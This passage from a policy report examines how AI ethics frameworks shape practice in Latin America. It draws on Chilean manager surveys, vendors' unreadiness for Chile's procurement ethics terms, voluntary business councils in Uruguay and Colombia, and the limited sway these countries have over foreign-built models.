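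The published findings mention no national framework, but the interviewers didn't ask about one. They asked about bias, which may also be why nobody brought up privacy. The researchers sorted the answers under six principles, citing a list from Microsoft. This suggests another difficulty in studying the frameworks' influence, because a developer who talks about fairness and transparency could have picked up those terms from the government, from Microsoft or from a university course.

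Training could become a more direct way to change how developers work. *Beyond the Algorithm* (2026) cites a survey of AI engineers and lawmakers in 20 countries, which found that few practitioners had any formal education in ethics. In Brazil, *Crossing the principle-practice gap in AI ethics with ethical problem-solving* (2024) offers free materials that teach developers how to use tools for finding and fixing ethical problems. The materials suit the Brazilian context and would address the complaint that principles are too abstract. It is not yet known whether they work, but a randomised trial like Cowgill's could answer that fairly cheaply.

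### What Chilean managers report

Two surveys also cover managers in Chile, who decide what developers have time to do. ESE Business School ran both with the consultancy PwC, using their own contact lists, so the results may not represent Chilean companies in general.

The larger survey, reported in *Inteligencia artificial responsable en empresas que operan en Chile* (Pezoa Bissières, Serrano Urrestarazu and Quiroz Castillo, 2024), received 642 responses in August 2024, almost three years after Chile published its AI policy.

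| What managers said about their organisation | Share |
|---|---|
| It follows a strict privacy policy when using AI | 34% |
| It has an ethical framework for developing AI | 9% |
| It regularly checks or audits its use of AI | 6% |
| Algorithmic bias was a very important concern in the past year | 6% |
| It had not considered algorithmic bias in the past year | 56% |

Only 5% of respondents said their organisation had fully integrated AI into its work, which may explain why these figures look bad for the policy. A company still trying out a chatbot may not need an ethical framework for development. Technology companies, which are the most likely to build AI, scored highest on the survey's index of ethical effort, at 58%. The group that includes the public sector scored 33%, close to the bottom.

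Privacy policies were much more common than ethical frameworks, perhaps because Chile has long had a privacy law. Companies also have commercial reasons to protect customers' data, so the law may not fully explain the difference.

The second survey, *Inteligencia artificial sostenible en empresas que operan en Chile* (Pezoa Bissières and Yankovic Barceló, 2025), had only 111 responses, collected in September and October 2025. About 60% of respondents, and 94% of those in small companies, said their company had no formal policy on ethical or responsible AI. About 38% were worried or very worried about legal and regulatory risks from AI, but only about 11% felt the same about their company's reputation. If managers elsewhere think similarly, fear of liability will influence companies more than the fear of embarrassment that the designers of Colombia's register had counted on.

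In the 2024 survey, 41% of managers wanted the law to set ethical limits on companies' use of AI, and 40% preferred each organisation to set its own. Among managers whose companies already had an ethical framework, 51% preferred self-regulation. They may have found that self-regulation works, or they may hope that having a framework will let them avoid legal limits.

### Vendors who did not know the requirements

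GobLab, a university laboratory, helped develop Chile's purchasing terms. Its acting director, Romina Garrido, told the Open Contracting Partnership in 2025 that one of the biggest challenges had been that the market was unprepared for the ethical requirements. Many potential vendors, even large ones, were unfamiliar with the idea of AI ethics and with what the requirements involved. Her team had to write guides, develop tools and invest in training, particularly for start-ups.

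Garrido did not give the number of vendors, and a laboratory that trains people has some reason to stress the need for training. Part of the project also took place before Chile published its AI policy, so some vendors could not yet have known about it. Even so, her account is hard to reconcile with the idea that international principles were already spreading through the profession, because large technology vendors should have been among the first to hear of them.

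Her account fits better with vendors learning about ethics when a contract depends on it, as SUSESO's suppliers seem to have done. Nobody has studied whether those suppliers kept testing for bias after ChileCompra withdrew the terms, or tested for it in work for private clients. If they did, the requirement would have become a professional norm. Researchers could find out by interviewing vendors that won AI contracts in 2023 and similar vendors that did not.

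A requirement can also shut out the companies least able to meet it. Deng and colleagues report that start-ups find it harder than large technology companies to make room for this work. Without help like GobLab's, a government that demands bias reports might keep buying from the same few big suppliers.

### Voluntary business schemes

Uruguay has set up a national business council on AI ethics, which Digital Watch's *Uruguay launches Latin America's first national AI ethics business council* describes as the region's first. The Uruguayan Chamber of Information Technologies leads the council, and UNESCO supports it. For 2026 the council planned to help businesses build ethical practices into their operations, improve their technical skills and promote Uruguay as a regional reference point. The announced plans contain no specific duties for members, such as publishing an audit, and no penalties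 for inaction.

Colombia's industry has a more detailed plan, mostly for setting up an organisation. *Roadmap for AI Governance in Latin America's Private Sector* (Díaz Parra, 2026) proposes a regional committee that would start in Chile, Colombia and Peru. The Colombian Chamber of Information Technology and Telecommunications, a trade association, would run it at first. The members would be business associations, not the companies that build AI. Governments, academics and civil society groups could join the discussions but not vote.

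The committee would share good practices, make recommendations to governments and connect AI sellers with buyers. It would have no binding authority, and the roadmap does not require members to test or disclose anything, so a company could benefit from the committee's work without changing its models.

The most promising part is the support for technical standards, especially ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how an organisation manages AI. An outside auditor can certify that a company meets the standard. Buyers can then ask for the certificate, and the company has a reason to keep complying so that it doesn't lose it. But the certificate covers management procedures, and a company with good procedures can still build a biased model.

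Both schemes are too new to judge by results. Either could be useful if its members agreed to publish their bias tests, or if governments took certification into account when awarding contracts.

### Models built abroad

There is no reliable figure for how much of the AI used in Latin America comes from abroad. For general-purpose models the share is probably very large, since American and Chinese companies make most of the leading ones. A national framework has little influence on these companies, because it is voluntary even for local firms and a developer in California is unlikely to follow guidance from Colombia's technology ministry.

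Local developers who build on these models can follow only part of a framework. A firm in Bogotá that turns one into a customer-service assistant can choose what the assistant is for, write its instructions and test its answers. It usually can't inspect the original training data, so it can't follow the recommendation in Colombia's Ethical Framework to clean that data to limit prejudice. Deng and colleagues cite studies in which developers reported this loss of visibility and control.

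Long supply chains also make it easier to feel that ethics is someone else's job. *Cost-of-Ethics Crisis* (2026) cites research by Widder and Nafus, who found that software engineers saw the ethical consequences of their work as too many steps away. The foreign company can say it doesn't control how customers use the model, and the local one can say it didn't build the model.

A buyer or regulator can change this if it controls something the foreign company wants. Brazil's data protection authority had leverage over Meta because Meta wanted to train its AI on Brazilians' posts. Chile's tax service lacked such leverage with its 22 chatbot subscriptions. Several governments buying together would have more leverage. Díaz Parra's committee would also seek more bargaining power with technology providers, although its members might use it to get lower prices instead of better documentation.

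When a supplier trains a model specially for an agency, as at SUSESO, the agency has more control over the model because it can influence the choice of data from the start.
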